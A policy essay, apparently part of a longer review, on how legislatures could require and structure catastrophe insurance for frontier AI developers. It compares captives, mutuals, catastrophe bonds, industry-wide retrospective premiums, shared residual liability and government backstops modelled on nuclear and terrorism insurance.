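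Insurers' prices were adequate for the part of the CrowdStrike outage losses they had agreed to pay, but this does not show that they had judged the whole risk correctly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the US losses alone in the tens of billions of dollars. Even if the total was only $10 billion and insurers paid $1.5 billion, the highest estimate of their payouts, they covered 15% of it.

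The good result for 2017 needs a similar correction. Much of NotPetya's cost fell on property and other policies that did not mention cyberattacks. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. The cyber loss ratio excludes payments under such policies, so 32.4% understates what the attack cost insurers. Trout also treats a ratio below 40% as a sign of overcharging, so by his own measure the price was too high that year.

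The line between recognised and unforeseen risks is also easier to draw afterwards. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and ransomware before 2020, but misjudged the size of the losses. Classing the ransomware losses as an unforeseen effect of the pandemic makes the record of cyber pricing look better, but almost any bad year has some cause that nobody predicted. The near-collapse of liability insurance in the 1980s does not fit this distinction well either, since lawsuits were the risk those insurers covered.

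Insurers could make the same mistake with AI. They know that a model might help someone attack a power grid, but they can't work out a premium from that alone. They may also be too relaxed about the AI risks they already cover. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another, only one in five businesses said it had mature controls for autonomous agents. Careful underwriters may have picked the better customers, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* doubts that this explains the whole difference. Insurers currently charge nothing for silent AI cover, as they charged nothing for terrorism cover before 2001.

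So the record supports only the narrower claim that insurers can usually sell limited amounts of cover for a recognised danger without going bankrupt. The limit largely prevents the premium from matching the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters that cost more than $50 billion. If a $50 billion disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm would be $500 million a year, but an insurer that had sold a $500 million policy would expect to pay only $5 million a year, so even a perfectly accurate premium would reflect only a hundredth of the expected harm.

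A deep mandate would raise that share by removing the low limits and exclusions that kept insurers profitable in the past, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would price the cover Trout wants the law to require. He suggests that the law also oblige insurers, perhaps with the government's help, to search regularly for threats they have not considered. This could prevent some surprises like those of 2001 and would cost little compared with the premiums, but insurers would still have to guess how likely each new threat was.

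## Choosing the insurer and paying for losses above the limit

Trout's preferred mandate would require each frontier developer to carry at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover. He expects ordinary insurers to sell at most about a quarter of that. Legislators who want the full $2 billion have to decide which other kinds of insurer may supply it and who pays when a disaster costs more.

### Four kinds of insurer

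| Insurer | Who bears the loss | Who sets the price | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurers | Their shareholders and reinsurers | Underwriters, in competition with one another | Nothing for the first few hundred million dollars; far more capital for the rest |
| Captive | The developer that owns it, apart from what it reinsures | In effect, the developer | The developer funds the company and obtains a licence |
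| Mutual | All the member developers | A board that the members choose | Rivals agree on capital, shares and inspections |
| Joint underwriting association | The participating insurers, in agreed shares | The association, under insurance regulators | Insurers agree to pool, or a law makes them |

Competition among ordinary insurers keeps prices down, but it also discourages them from spending money on safety. If an insurer pays for research that makes a developer less dangerous, a rival might win that customer the next year by offering a lower premium.

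Captives are common among large companies, which often use them to meet legal insurance requirements such as workers' compensation. Trout names Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as owners of captives. With a captive, the parent avoids paying an outside insurer's profit margin and can share less information with outsiders. The captive has fewer forms to file with regulators, can write cover that fits its parent exactly and can buy reinsurance directly.

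### Why Trout would bar captives

Trout wants to exclude "pure" captives, which insure only their parent company. A captive does nothing to correct the overconfidence and competitive pressure that he thinks make developers careless, since the same managers control both companies. If those managers think a catastrophe is nearly impossible, the captive will charge a very low premium.

The cover may also be worth less than it appears. Suppose a developer puts $100 million into a captive insurer, which issues the developer a $2 billion policy. After a $2 billion loss, the captive can pay only $100 million, and the developer has to pay the rest. If the disaster has bankrupted the developer, victims receive a twentieth of the promised amount. Solvency rules require a captive to hold a minimum amount of capital, but that minimum may be less than the policy limit.

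Trout would accept only insurers with a high financial-strength rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best. An insurer with $300 million of capital that sells $2 billion of cover is itself judgment-proof. It would not bear losses beyond its capital, so it can charge too little. An ordinary insurer would lose customers if it lost its rating, but a captive has no customers besides its owner. A new mutual, the kind of insurer Trout most wants to see, might struggle to earn an A because it would have only a handful of members, who could all suffer a loss at once. The rating requirement could therefore exclude it unless its members put in a great deal of capital at the start.

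### The case for letting rich developers insure themselves

A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay a $2 billion claim itself. Cover for that amount, if insurers would sell it, would cost $160 million a year at a premium of 8% of the limit. If a full loss has a 1% chance each year, the expected loss is $20 million a year, so the developer would pay $140 million more than that annually. Buying the cover would also require it to show its security arrangements to outsiders. Self-insurance creates no moral hazard on the $2 billion, because the developer loses its own money. Nuclear operators may already rely on their own resources if they can show they have enough.

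Self-insurance is weak because much of an AI company's market value depends on expected future profits, and a catastrophe caused by its model could destroy that value just as the claims arrived. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns that the AI investment boom may be a bubble. A legislature that allows self-insurance should therefore require developers to hold cash or government bonds in a trust that other creditors cannot reach.

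Trout also objects that self-insurance by the largest companies would leave the smaller developers without an insurance market. If three of five developers insure themselves, an insurer has only two customers to spread its costs across.

A compromise would let a developer insure itself for most of the $2 billion but require an independent insurer to carry, say, $500 million. Trout thinks that is about the most the market could supply. The insurer would probably also examine a policy that large carefully, because people in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million receive much closer scrutiny than smaller ones.

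### A mutual or a joint underwriting association

Trout wants policymakers to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. He expects the association to charge much higher premiums, because its insurers want a profit while a mutual returns any surplus to its members. He also thinks a mutual would spend more on safety, because its members know the technology, could lend it engineers and would lose money when one of them was careless.

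The nuclear industry offers some evidence that such pressure works. Trout notes that NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. In one case, a utility had not acted on the institute's warnings, so the institute sent them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

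An AI mutual would have far fewer members, which would mainly affect how much capital it needs. Suppose five developers each want a $2 billion policy, each has a 1% chance of a full loss in a year, and the mutual must hold enough capital to pay its once-in-250-years loss. If the losses are independent, it must hold $2 billion, or $400 million from each member. If a single flaw would cause all five losses at once, it must hold $10 billion, or $2 billion from each member. Each member would then contribute as much as it would need to insure itself, so the mutual would spread no risk. It could still inspect its members, but a shared standard-setting body could do that without selling insurance.

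*Underwriting the Agent Economy* does not expect conventional insurers and reinsurers to supply most of an AI mutual's capacity. Outside money would still help, and NEIL does work with such companies.

Another difficulty is that the members control the mutual's prices. They want low premiums, and if they set them too low, they pay for the resulting losses only up to the mutual's limit, while the public bears the rest. A regulator would need to review the premiums or appoint independent directors.

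Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers as an example of government forcing insurers to offer cover through an association. It is a poor example, because according to Arceneaux and colleagues, insurers had already formed a pool and offered $60 million of cover in 1956, a year before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Congress did make the risk more attractive by limiting liability.

Requiring insurers to cover AI developers would also make them risk a larger share of their surplus than the nuclear pool did. Covering five developers for $2 billion each against a failure common to all five would put $10 billion at risk, or about 0.9% of the surplus of all US property and liability insurers. Members of the nuclear pool risked about 0.1% of their surplus at one site. If only one state required insurers to provide this cover, some might stop doing business there.

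### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. A developer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds to investors and holds the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a specified disaster occurs, the investors lose their money and the company uses it to pay for the damage. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends.

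The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would want that plus four to six times as much again for the uncertainty, so the developer would pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, their $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. That is no more for all five together than Trout thinks one developer could buy from ordinary insurers. The proposal suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which at the same rates would cost developers between $300 million and $700 million a year.

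Victims would not have to worry about an insolvent insurer, because the bond's money is set aside in advance. But if the bond pays the developer and the developer is bankrupt, other creditors may claim a share, so the law would have to direct the money to victims.

The terms for releasing the money must balance speed and accuracy. If the bond pays when a court awards damages, victims may wait years. Victims could be paid quickly if the trigger is a measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of computing power without permission, but the event may turn out to be harmless, or a disaster may happen without it. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow after the event and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

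Investors like catastrophe bonds that cover hurricanes partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares, so bondholders who also own technology stocks would lose money on both. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. It might equally mean that investors did not want bonds that lose money when their stocks fall, or that they could not judge the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover and that issuing one still requires an expensive risk assessment.

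### Charging the whole industry after a disaster

Mutuals and bonds raise money in advance, whereas the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums would raise about $15 billion after an accident. For six AI developers to match that, each would have to promise

$15 billion ÷ 6 = $2.5 billion

This is about 16 times the most a company can owe for each reactor. It is less extreme than it looks, because a company with 16 reactors could owe the same amount.

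The small number of members matters more when one of them cannot pay. If the payment for one of 95 reactors is missed, the layer shrinks by about 1%. If the developer at fault is insolvent, which is quite likely after a disaster, the other five raise $12.5 billion, a sixth less than the full $15 billion. They would have to pay $3 billion each to make up the difference.

Nuclear operators pay their premiums over several years, and no more than about 16% of the total in any one year. An equivalent rule for AI would limit each developer's payments to about $390 million a year. That would make default less likely, but the six developers together would pay only about $2.3 billion in the first year, so someone would have to lend victims the rest.

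Whether rivals would accept this depends on how dangerous they think the others are. Suppose every developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $15 billion loss above its insurance, and could pay it. Without the scheme, each expects to pay $150 million a year. With it, each pays $2.5 billion whenever any of the six has a disaster, so its expected cost is

6 × 1% × $2.5 billion = $150 million

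The average cost is the same, but the most a developer can lose in one disaster falls from $15 billion to $2.5 billion, which most companies would welcome.

If one developer is ten times safer than the others, it expects to pay $15 million a year on its own but $127.5 million inside the scheme, almost all of it for its rivals' disasters. The safest developers, which a legislature would most like to reward, therefore have the strongest reason to refuse to join. A voluntary scheme would probably fail, so the law would have to compel developers to join or offer them something in return. Congress capped the total liability of nuclear operators, and a similar cap might persuade AI developers to join.

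Equal shares also weaken each member's own reason to be careful, because the developer at fault pays only a sixth of the loss.

A start-up with $1 billion could not keep a promise to pay $2.5 billion. The law could instead divide the $15 billion in proportion to revenue. If six developers earned $60 billion, $50 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion, the largest would owe $6 billion and the smallest $200 million. This is affordable, but the smallest developer could then cause a disaster that cost its rivals $14.8 billion. Those rivals would have good reason to inspect it closely, and also to lobby for rules that kept newcomers out.

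### Making rivals pay what the guilty developer cannot

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a version that protects developers' incentive to be careful. The developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until it had nothing left, and the other developers would then cover the rest. US states protect policyholders of failed insurers through a similar arrangement, called a guaranty association, in which the surviving insurers contribute towards the unpaid claims.

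Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, charges banks in a comparable way.

Friedman expects developers to respond by watching one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting and restraining dangerous AI behaviour. A company that builds such a tool cannot easily profit from it, because others can copy it. If the company also had to pay for its rivals' disasters, it would gain from giving the tool away. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow these agreements under antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

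The developers might also set up a mutual to insure themselves against the new liability, with basic cover for members that met minimum standards and more for those that did better. Many of the largest US law firms jointly own mutuals, even though they compete with each other and could buy commercial cover. But law firms are easier to insure jointly than AI developers, because one firm's bad advice rarely causes losses at all the others.

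Friedman also considers letting rivals pay before the liable developer is bankrupt, because that developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy its assets and hire its staff. The law could set the trigger at a fixed sum or a percentage of the developer's resources, or leave the decision to an agency. To limit moral hazard, the developer would have to repay its rivals over time and could lose access to government grants. This exception would be hard to administer, since every failing developer would claim to be close to a discovery.

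The formula for dividing the bill is a more serious weakness. It relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. Two developers of equal size would owe the same share even if one had far better safeguards, so neither could lower its share by becoming safer. The formula could include audit results, but auditors would first need a way to measure safety reliably enough to justify using it to divide billions of dollars in losses.

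Developers may also know too little about one another's work to monitor each other. They keep the details of their models secret, and an inspector from a rival company would threaten their trade secrets. They would more readily accept an independent auditor working for all of them.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets and a $2 billion policy causes a $60 billion disaster, and five other developers can afford to contribute. The table compares three ways of dividing the loss.

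| Who pays | Nuclear model, $2.5 billion from each of six | Friedman's proposal | Friedman's order, with rivals capped at $2.5 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer at fault | $2.5 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| The five others | $12.5 billion | $38 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Left for government or victims | $43 billion | Nothing | $25.5 billion |

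Friedman's version would in theory compensate victims best, but it charges the five rivals an average of $7.6 billion each for a loss they did not cause, at a time when investors may be leaving the whole industry. If that bankrupts one of them, the others owe even more. The capped version seems the better choice because it keeps the developer that caused the loss fully liable and gives its rivals a definite sum to prepare for, although it leaves the government to decide whether to cover a large remaining loss.

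### The original nuclear indemnity

Congress faced the same gap in 1957, when operators could buy only $60 million of insurance. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, the federal government promised to pay up to $500 million more. In return, it charged operators $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce, or $90,000 for a large reactor of 3,000 megawatts.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that a fee based on power output could encourage operators to be careful only about the size of the reactor they built, because a badly run plant paid the same as a well-run one with the same output.

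The government later shifted most of this risk to the industry. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, at first up to $5 million per reactor. By late 1982 the scheme included 80 reactors, so it could raise $400 million. Together with $160 million of insurance, this equalled the $560 million limit on liability, so the government no longer had to cover any losses below the limit for large reactors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes government as the third layer of today's scheme, but for large reactors that layer is only Congress's promise to consider what to do about losses above the limit.

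The useful precedent for AI is the gradual transfer of the cost of losses above the limit from taxpayers to industry. The number of frontier developers is unlikely to grow to 80, so the law would have to raise the amount each one owes. That amount might start at $500 million per developer, for example, and rise to $2.5 billion over ten years as the public share fell.

### The terrorism insurance programme

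When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, the US government backed the insurers rather than insuring their customers directly. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government promises to pay part of the claims.

The Treasury Secretary must first certify that an event was an act of terrorism, which requires at least $5 million of insured losses. Under the terms in force since 2020, federal payments begin only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government pays 80% of losses above the deductible and the insurer pays 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion in the year.

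Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums and owes $700 million after an attack. It pays the $200 million deductible and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million and can later recover some or all of that through a surcharge on policyholders.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Supporters answer that the programme keeps cover available, and that lenders require that cover before financing buildings. BOMA International (2026), an association of building owners, says that some borrowers fell into technical default when the programme lapsed for two weeks in 2014–15. The programme's sponsor in the House, quoted in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts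 of terrorism* (2026), says it has never had a claim. The programme's effect on the supply of insurance is therefore much better established than its ability to pay claims.

The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it for seven years and to double the certification threshold to $10 million from 2029, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The Senate passed its own extension in September, but Rosanes's *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026) reported that the two bills still differed on important thresholds.

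The terrorism insurance formula would work badly for AI because it ties the deductible to premiums. Insurers that cover terrorism collect large premiums from their ordinary business, so their deductibles are large. An AI mutual might collect only $200 million a year, which would make its deductible $40 million. If it owed $10 billion, the government would pay nearly $8 billion. An AI backstop would need a deductible in the billions, or one that grew with the developers' resources.

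Certification would also be harder. Officials can usually tell whether a bombing was an act of terrorism, but they might argue for years about whether an AI model made an epidemic possible. The House bill would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun a certification, and an AI law should probably add a deadline for the decision.

### Government as insurer of last resort

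In a paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes a scheme that would charge developers in advance according to how dangerous their models are. Developers would have to join and pay a fee for each training run if they train a model above a set level of "effective compute", which is the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer uses them. The government would cover the resulting disasters directly, without an insurer.

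To set the fee, an agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely those disasters are. If the agency put the harm from one kind of disaster at $500 billion and the experts gave a model a 0.1% chance of causing it, the fee would be $500 million. A developer that persuaded the experts it had halved the risk would save $250 million on its next run.

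The survey would include the developers, because they know most about their own models. They also have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout's answer is a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an opinion and also predicts what others will say. It pays people more for opinions that prove more common than the group predicted. The main part of the score is

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

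Suppose the group predicts that 20% of experts will put the chance of a disaster above one in a thousand, but 40% do. Those experts each score ln(40 ÷ 20), or 0.69. The group expected 80% to give the other answer, but 60% did, so they each score ln(60 ÷ 80), or −0.29. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so each expert expects to score best by answering honestly if most of the others do too.

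Independent experts would greatly outnumber the developers in the survey. The agency could also ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. Each developer could then influence only its rivals' fees and would have no reason to play down the risks of their models. Trout proposes heavy fines for developers that collude, rewards for whistleblowers and a ban on private surveys of the same experts shortly before the survey.

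Unlike inspection, the method lets developers report how dangerous they think a model is without revealing how it works. But it rewards experts for giving their honest opinions, which may all be wrong. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fee income would pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add money by a formula called quadratic financing, which sets a project's total budget at

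(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. A project that receives $4 million from a single developer gets no public money, because the formula gives $4 million. If four developers contribute $1 million each, it gives $16 million, and the government adds $12 million. The formula favours research that many developers want, but it also tempts them to support one another's projects to collect the subsidy, so Trout would police collusion here as well.

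Trout suggests that the programme should expire or gradually hand risk back to the industry, as the nuclear scheme did.

### Objections to a public guarantee

A government promise to pay for AI disasters could subsidize some of the world's most valuable companies. Tran questions using public money to underwrite a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good the way vaccination does. The usual reply is that the government already bears the risk because it could not credibly refuse to help the victims of a huge disaster, so it may as well charge developers and set conditions beforehand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests requiring better security and more openness in return for the government's backing. It adds that the government could give insurers summary results from its classified tests of models, which no private inspector could produce.

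That reply justifies a government guarantee only if developers pay a proper fee for it. An explicit promise may also commit the government to paying more than it otherwise would, and developers would lobby to keep the fee low.

A guarantee can also make developers less careful, but how much depends on when it starts paying. If a developer has $50 billion and the government starts paying once losses pass $15 billion, the guarantee protects the other $35 billion. If the government pays only after the developer's assets are gone, the developer loses everything with or without the guarantee. Creditors and business partners might still watch the developer less closely if they expected a rescue, so the law should compensate victims without rescuing the company.

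The hardest objection concerns the price. A flat fee doesn't reward safety, and a risk-based fee depends on a probability that nobody knows. Gabriel Weil would avoid advance estimates by using punitive damages after smaller accidents. If a model caused $10 million of harm in an incident that had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, a court could add $1 billion to the damages. Trout replies that this use of punitive damages would be new and might be unconstitutional, that some disasters would not be preceded by smaller accidents, and that juries would guess the odds inconsistently. A survey of experts at least produces one estimate for everybody, and developers know the fee before they start training. But the experts might have no real incident to examine, as a court would under Weil's proposal.

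### Losses that no layer can compensate

Even a well-funded scheme would cover only a small fraction of the losses from the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A $15 billion industry layer would cover less than 0.1% of a loss that size. Sharing liability among six equally rich developers could raise at most six times what one of them has.

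Much of the damage would also fall outside liability law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes only a little over a third of the cost of the September 2001 attacks to deaths, injuries and destroyed property, and most of the rest to the effect of fear on the economy. A restaurant that closed because people stopped travelling would rarely have anyone to sue, and neither would people who could not trace their injury to a particular model.

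Victims abroad might receive nothing from a US scheme. Tran points out that countries differ in their liability rules, courts and damages awards, and that no single state may be able to pay for a global disaster. Congress would have to decide whether a family in India could claim from the developers' fund on the same terms as a family in Ohio, and it might well refuse to allow this.

Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against a disaster that threatens human survival. If experts gave a model a one in a million chance of causing human extinction and an agency valued that loss at $1,000 trillion, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion. The fee might make the developer more careful, but it would be a tax rather than insurance, because nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction.

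## Judging whether compulsory cover makes developers safer

Compulsory insurance might make frontier developers no more careful, or even less careful, even if a legislature settles the amount, the price and the insurer and every developer buys a policy. An insured company has less reason to prevent losses (moral hazard), but an insurer can strengthen that reason by inspecting the company, setting conditions and charging less when the risk falls. Nobody has tested which effect is larger for AI developers, so the evidence has to come from economic reasoning and other industries.

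### When insurance can increase care

Trout starts from an ideal case in which companies are rational and well informed, and courts make them pay for all the harm they cause. Insurance cannot improve safety in that case, because companies already take the right amount of care. It can help only where something makes companies take too little care and the insurer can correct it.

A short calculation shows what this means for a developer that considers only its own finances. Let A be what the developer can pay, h the harm from an accident and L the policy limit. Let k be the share of any change in risk that the premium reflects, so k is 1 if halving the risk halves the premium, and 0 if the premium ignores safety. Without insurance, the developer's reason to prevent the accident depends on min(A, h), the most it can lose. If it has a policy that pays first, and the harm is at least as large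 as the limit, its reason depends on

kL + min(A, h − L)

The table uses this to show how much a developer with a $2 billion policy would save each year from a safety programme that cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%.

| What the developer can pay | Harm | Saving without insurance | Saving if the premium reflects a quarter of the improvement | Saving if the premium reflects all of it |
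|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $200 billion | $500 million | $502.5 million | $510 million |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $5 million | $7.5 million | $15 million |

Insurance cannot make a developer more careful if the developer could pay for the whole accident itself. At best, an accurate premium restores the incentive that the policy removed. If the harm exceeds the developer's assets and the policy limit combined, an accident would still take everything the developer has, so the policy cannot make it less careful, and an accurate premium gives it an extra reason to improve. In the table, this can triple the small developer's reward for the safety programme, but it adds at most 2% to the rich developer's.

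Premiums alone are a poor reason to make rich developers insure. The case for requiring them to insure must be that they misjudge their own risks, or that insurers do more than charge premiums. An insurer can require safeguards, pay for safety research or refuse to sell a policy.

Insurers can reduce what they pay without reducing harm. Trout gives the example of a company that destroys the records of its own negligence. He also cites research which found that insurers covering employers against employees' claims mostly coached them to avoid lawsuits. Strict liability makes such tactics less useful, because a company cannot escape liability by hiding evidence that it was careless.

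The liability rule matters even more if one specialised insurer covers the whole industry, as Trout hopes. Courts judge negligence partly by what other companies do, so research that raised the industry's safety standard could make all of that insurer's customers easier to sue. The insurer would want to bring the worst developer up to the usual standard but might not want that standard to rise.

### Whether the largest developers could pay

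Trout tests whether developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay $20 billion, the most insurance he thinks any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta clearly could in mid-2025, when each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. He is less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have gone bankrupt unless investors rescued them.

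Both companies have grown so much since then that his figures for them are out of date.

| | Trout's figures from mid-2025 | Reports from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $3.7 billion in 2024 | Nearly $70 billion a year |
| OpenAI's value | $300 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Anthropic's revenue | About $2 billion a year | More than $65 billion a year |
| Anthropic's value | About $60 billion | Possibly more than $1 trillion |

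The newer figures are less certain than company accounts. Axios relied on unnamed sources for *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and Reuters on a single source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). OpenAI's new valuation is what it was seeking from investors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), and Anthropic's is the estimate CBS News reported. But the change is too large for these doubts to matter much, since a $20 billion loss equalled about ten years of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2025 and now equals less than four months of it.

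Both companies spend heavily on computing, so not all of their revenue is spare cash. But OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion in one round. A company that can raise that much could probably find $20 billion, unless the disaster scared investors away.

Much larger losses could still bankrupt any of these companies. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed what any plausible policy would cover. If a developer can pay $100 billion itself and has another $20 billion of insurance cover, $380 billion of the damages from a $500 billion disaster would go unpaid.

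For losses that insurers could cover, the risk that a developer couldn't pay damages is now mainly a reason to require smaller developers to carry insurance. Requiring the largest developers to carry it needs a different justification.

### Racing, shared research and overconfidence

Trout argues that the race for market share gives developers little incentive to prevent rare catastrophes. Developers expect an early lead to bring a lasting advantage, so they favour research that makes their models more capable. Fixing faults that customers notice also wins sales, but preventing a rare catastrophe does not. He cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after releasing a model, and that OpenAI closed its team working on the control of superhuman AI.

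Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. Fewer answered "much more" when the examples of safety research included work on biased AI decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that developers neglect catastrophic risks most. All this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and we can't tell from it how much more care would be right.

Accurate premiums would not slow the race between developers. Trout accepts that if an insurer charged each developer only its expected losses, the developer would face the same choices as before. An insurer could help by setting a minimum standard for all its customers, since it has no stake in which of them wins. A developer loses less ground by spending six weeks on a safety test if its rivals have to do the same.

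A related problem is that a company pays for safety research early, and its rivals can copy the results. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI who is otherwise optimistic about liability concedes that liability alone will not solve this.

An insurer that covered every developer would gain more from safety research than any one of them. Suppose it sells five developers $2 billion of cover each, and each has a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss in a year. Research that cuts the risk by a tenth would save the insurer $10 million a year on average, but would save a single uninsured developer only $2 million. If the research costs $5 million a year, the insurer will pay for it, but no developer will fund it alone.

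But the insurer gains only from avoiding losses up to the policy limit. If each disaster would cost $200 billion, the research is worth $1 billion a year to society but saves the insurer only $10 million. A developer with $100 billion to lose would save $100 million, so it has more reason than its insurer to fund the research, provided it believes the danger is real.

Trout doubts that developers take rare losses into account. Start-up founders tend to be optimistic, and venture capital rewards them for taking risks. Frequent accidents would correct their optimism, but rare ones may not until it is too late. Insurers have to think about rare losses, partly because regulators check that they could survive them. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

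Overconfidence seems the best of Trout's reasons for making rich developers insure, but paying a premium may not correct it. He thinks OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He concludes that developers' inability to pay large damages isn't the main problem. But if a $20 billion reserve wouldn't change a founder's behaviour, a much smaller premium probably wouldn't either. A $2 billion policy at $160 million a year would cost Anthropic about a quarter of 1% of its reported revenue.

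Being short of money can also make start-ups less careful. In a 2017 model by economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout discusses, a company that mainly fears running out of money takes too little care, while one that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take too much. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help companies in financial trouble. Trout replies that insurers can require safeguards as well as charge premiums, though he accepts that large premiums could become a major cost.

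### Fuel tanks

The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks in the United States. Most are at petrol stations, where tanks and pipes slowly corrode and leak. More than 30 states had public funds to pay to clean up the leaks, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. Unlike private insurers, these funds rarely charge owners based on risk.

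*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of data on individual sites and changes over time in who paid for clean-ups. It found that tank leaks became less common when a state closed its clean-up fund and owners had to turn to private insurers, who gave them a financial reason to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak. An earlier version (2009) put the fall at more than 20%, which in one state meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and a benefit of more than $400 million.

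This is good evidence that insurance with risk-based prices can work better than insurance without them. It does not compare insured owners with uninsured ones, who would have had to pay for leaks themselves. Insurers also had many losses to learn from. If the 3,000 leaks avoided were a fifth of the total, the state would otherwise have had about 15,000 over the eight years.

Trout counts leaking storage tanks among the catastrophic risks that insurers are good at reducing. But each avoided leak in this study was worth only about $130,000, and he defines a catastrophe as a loss of more than $100 million. The study is therefore much better evidence for insuring common, measurable accidents than for insuring AI disasters.

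Compulsory cover may be more relevant to small developers. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found that small tank owners could escape fines by declaring bankruptcy, and that firms ignored rules requiring them to manage the risk. Insurance could still lead them to take the right amount of care.

### Pollution insurance in China

Evidence from Chinese pollution insurance is less encouraging. The insurance began at different times in different places, so Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, could compare how firms changed after it arrived with how other firms changed over the same period. Firms made less effort to treat their water pollution once the insurance was in place, though the effect was weaker where officials supervised firms strictly.

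Trout cites another Chinese study, Shi and colleagues' *The Impact of Insurance on Pollution Emissions* (2023), as showing a weak improvement at best. He thinks insurers do little about small, frequent pollution and much more about rare disasters. That would explain the Chinese results, but the fuel-tank leaks don't fit the pattern, so it is hardly established.

*Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, by Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, examines a Shenzhen mandate that required electroplating firms and circuit board makers to buy pollution insurance. It compares these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no mandate. Annual violations per firm fell by 0.48, or 72%, which implies a drop from about 0.67 to 0.19.

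Only about half of the firms complied with the mandate, yet both insured and uninsured firms improved. The researchers think firms expected their future premiums to depend on past violations. Insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, apparently because of moral hazard. Insurance may therefore have both reduced and increased violations in the same city, with the reduction several times larger. But the uninsured firms had no insurer inspecting them, so insurers' inspections cannot explain their improvement. They may also have feared closer attention from officials.

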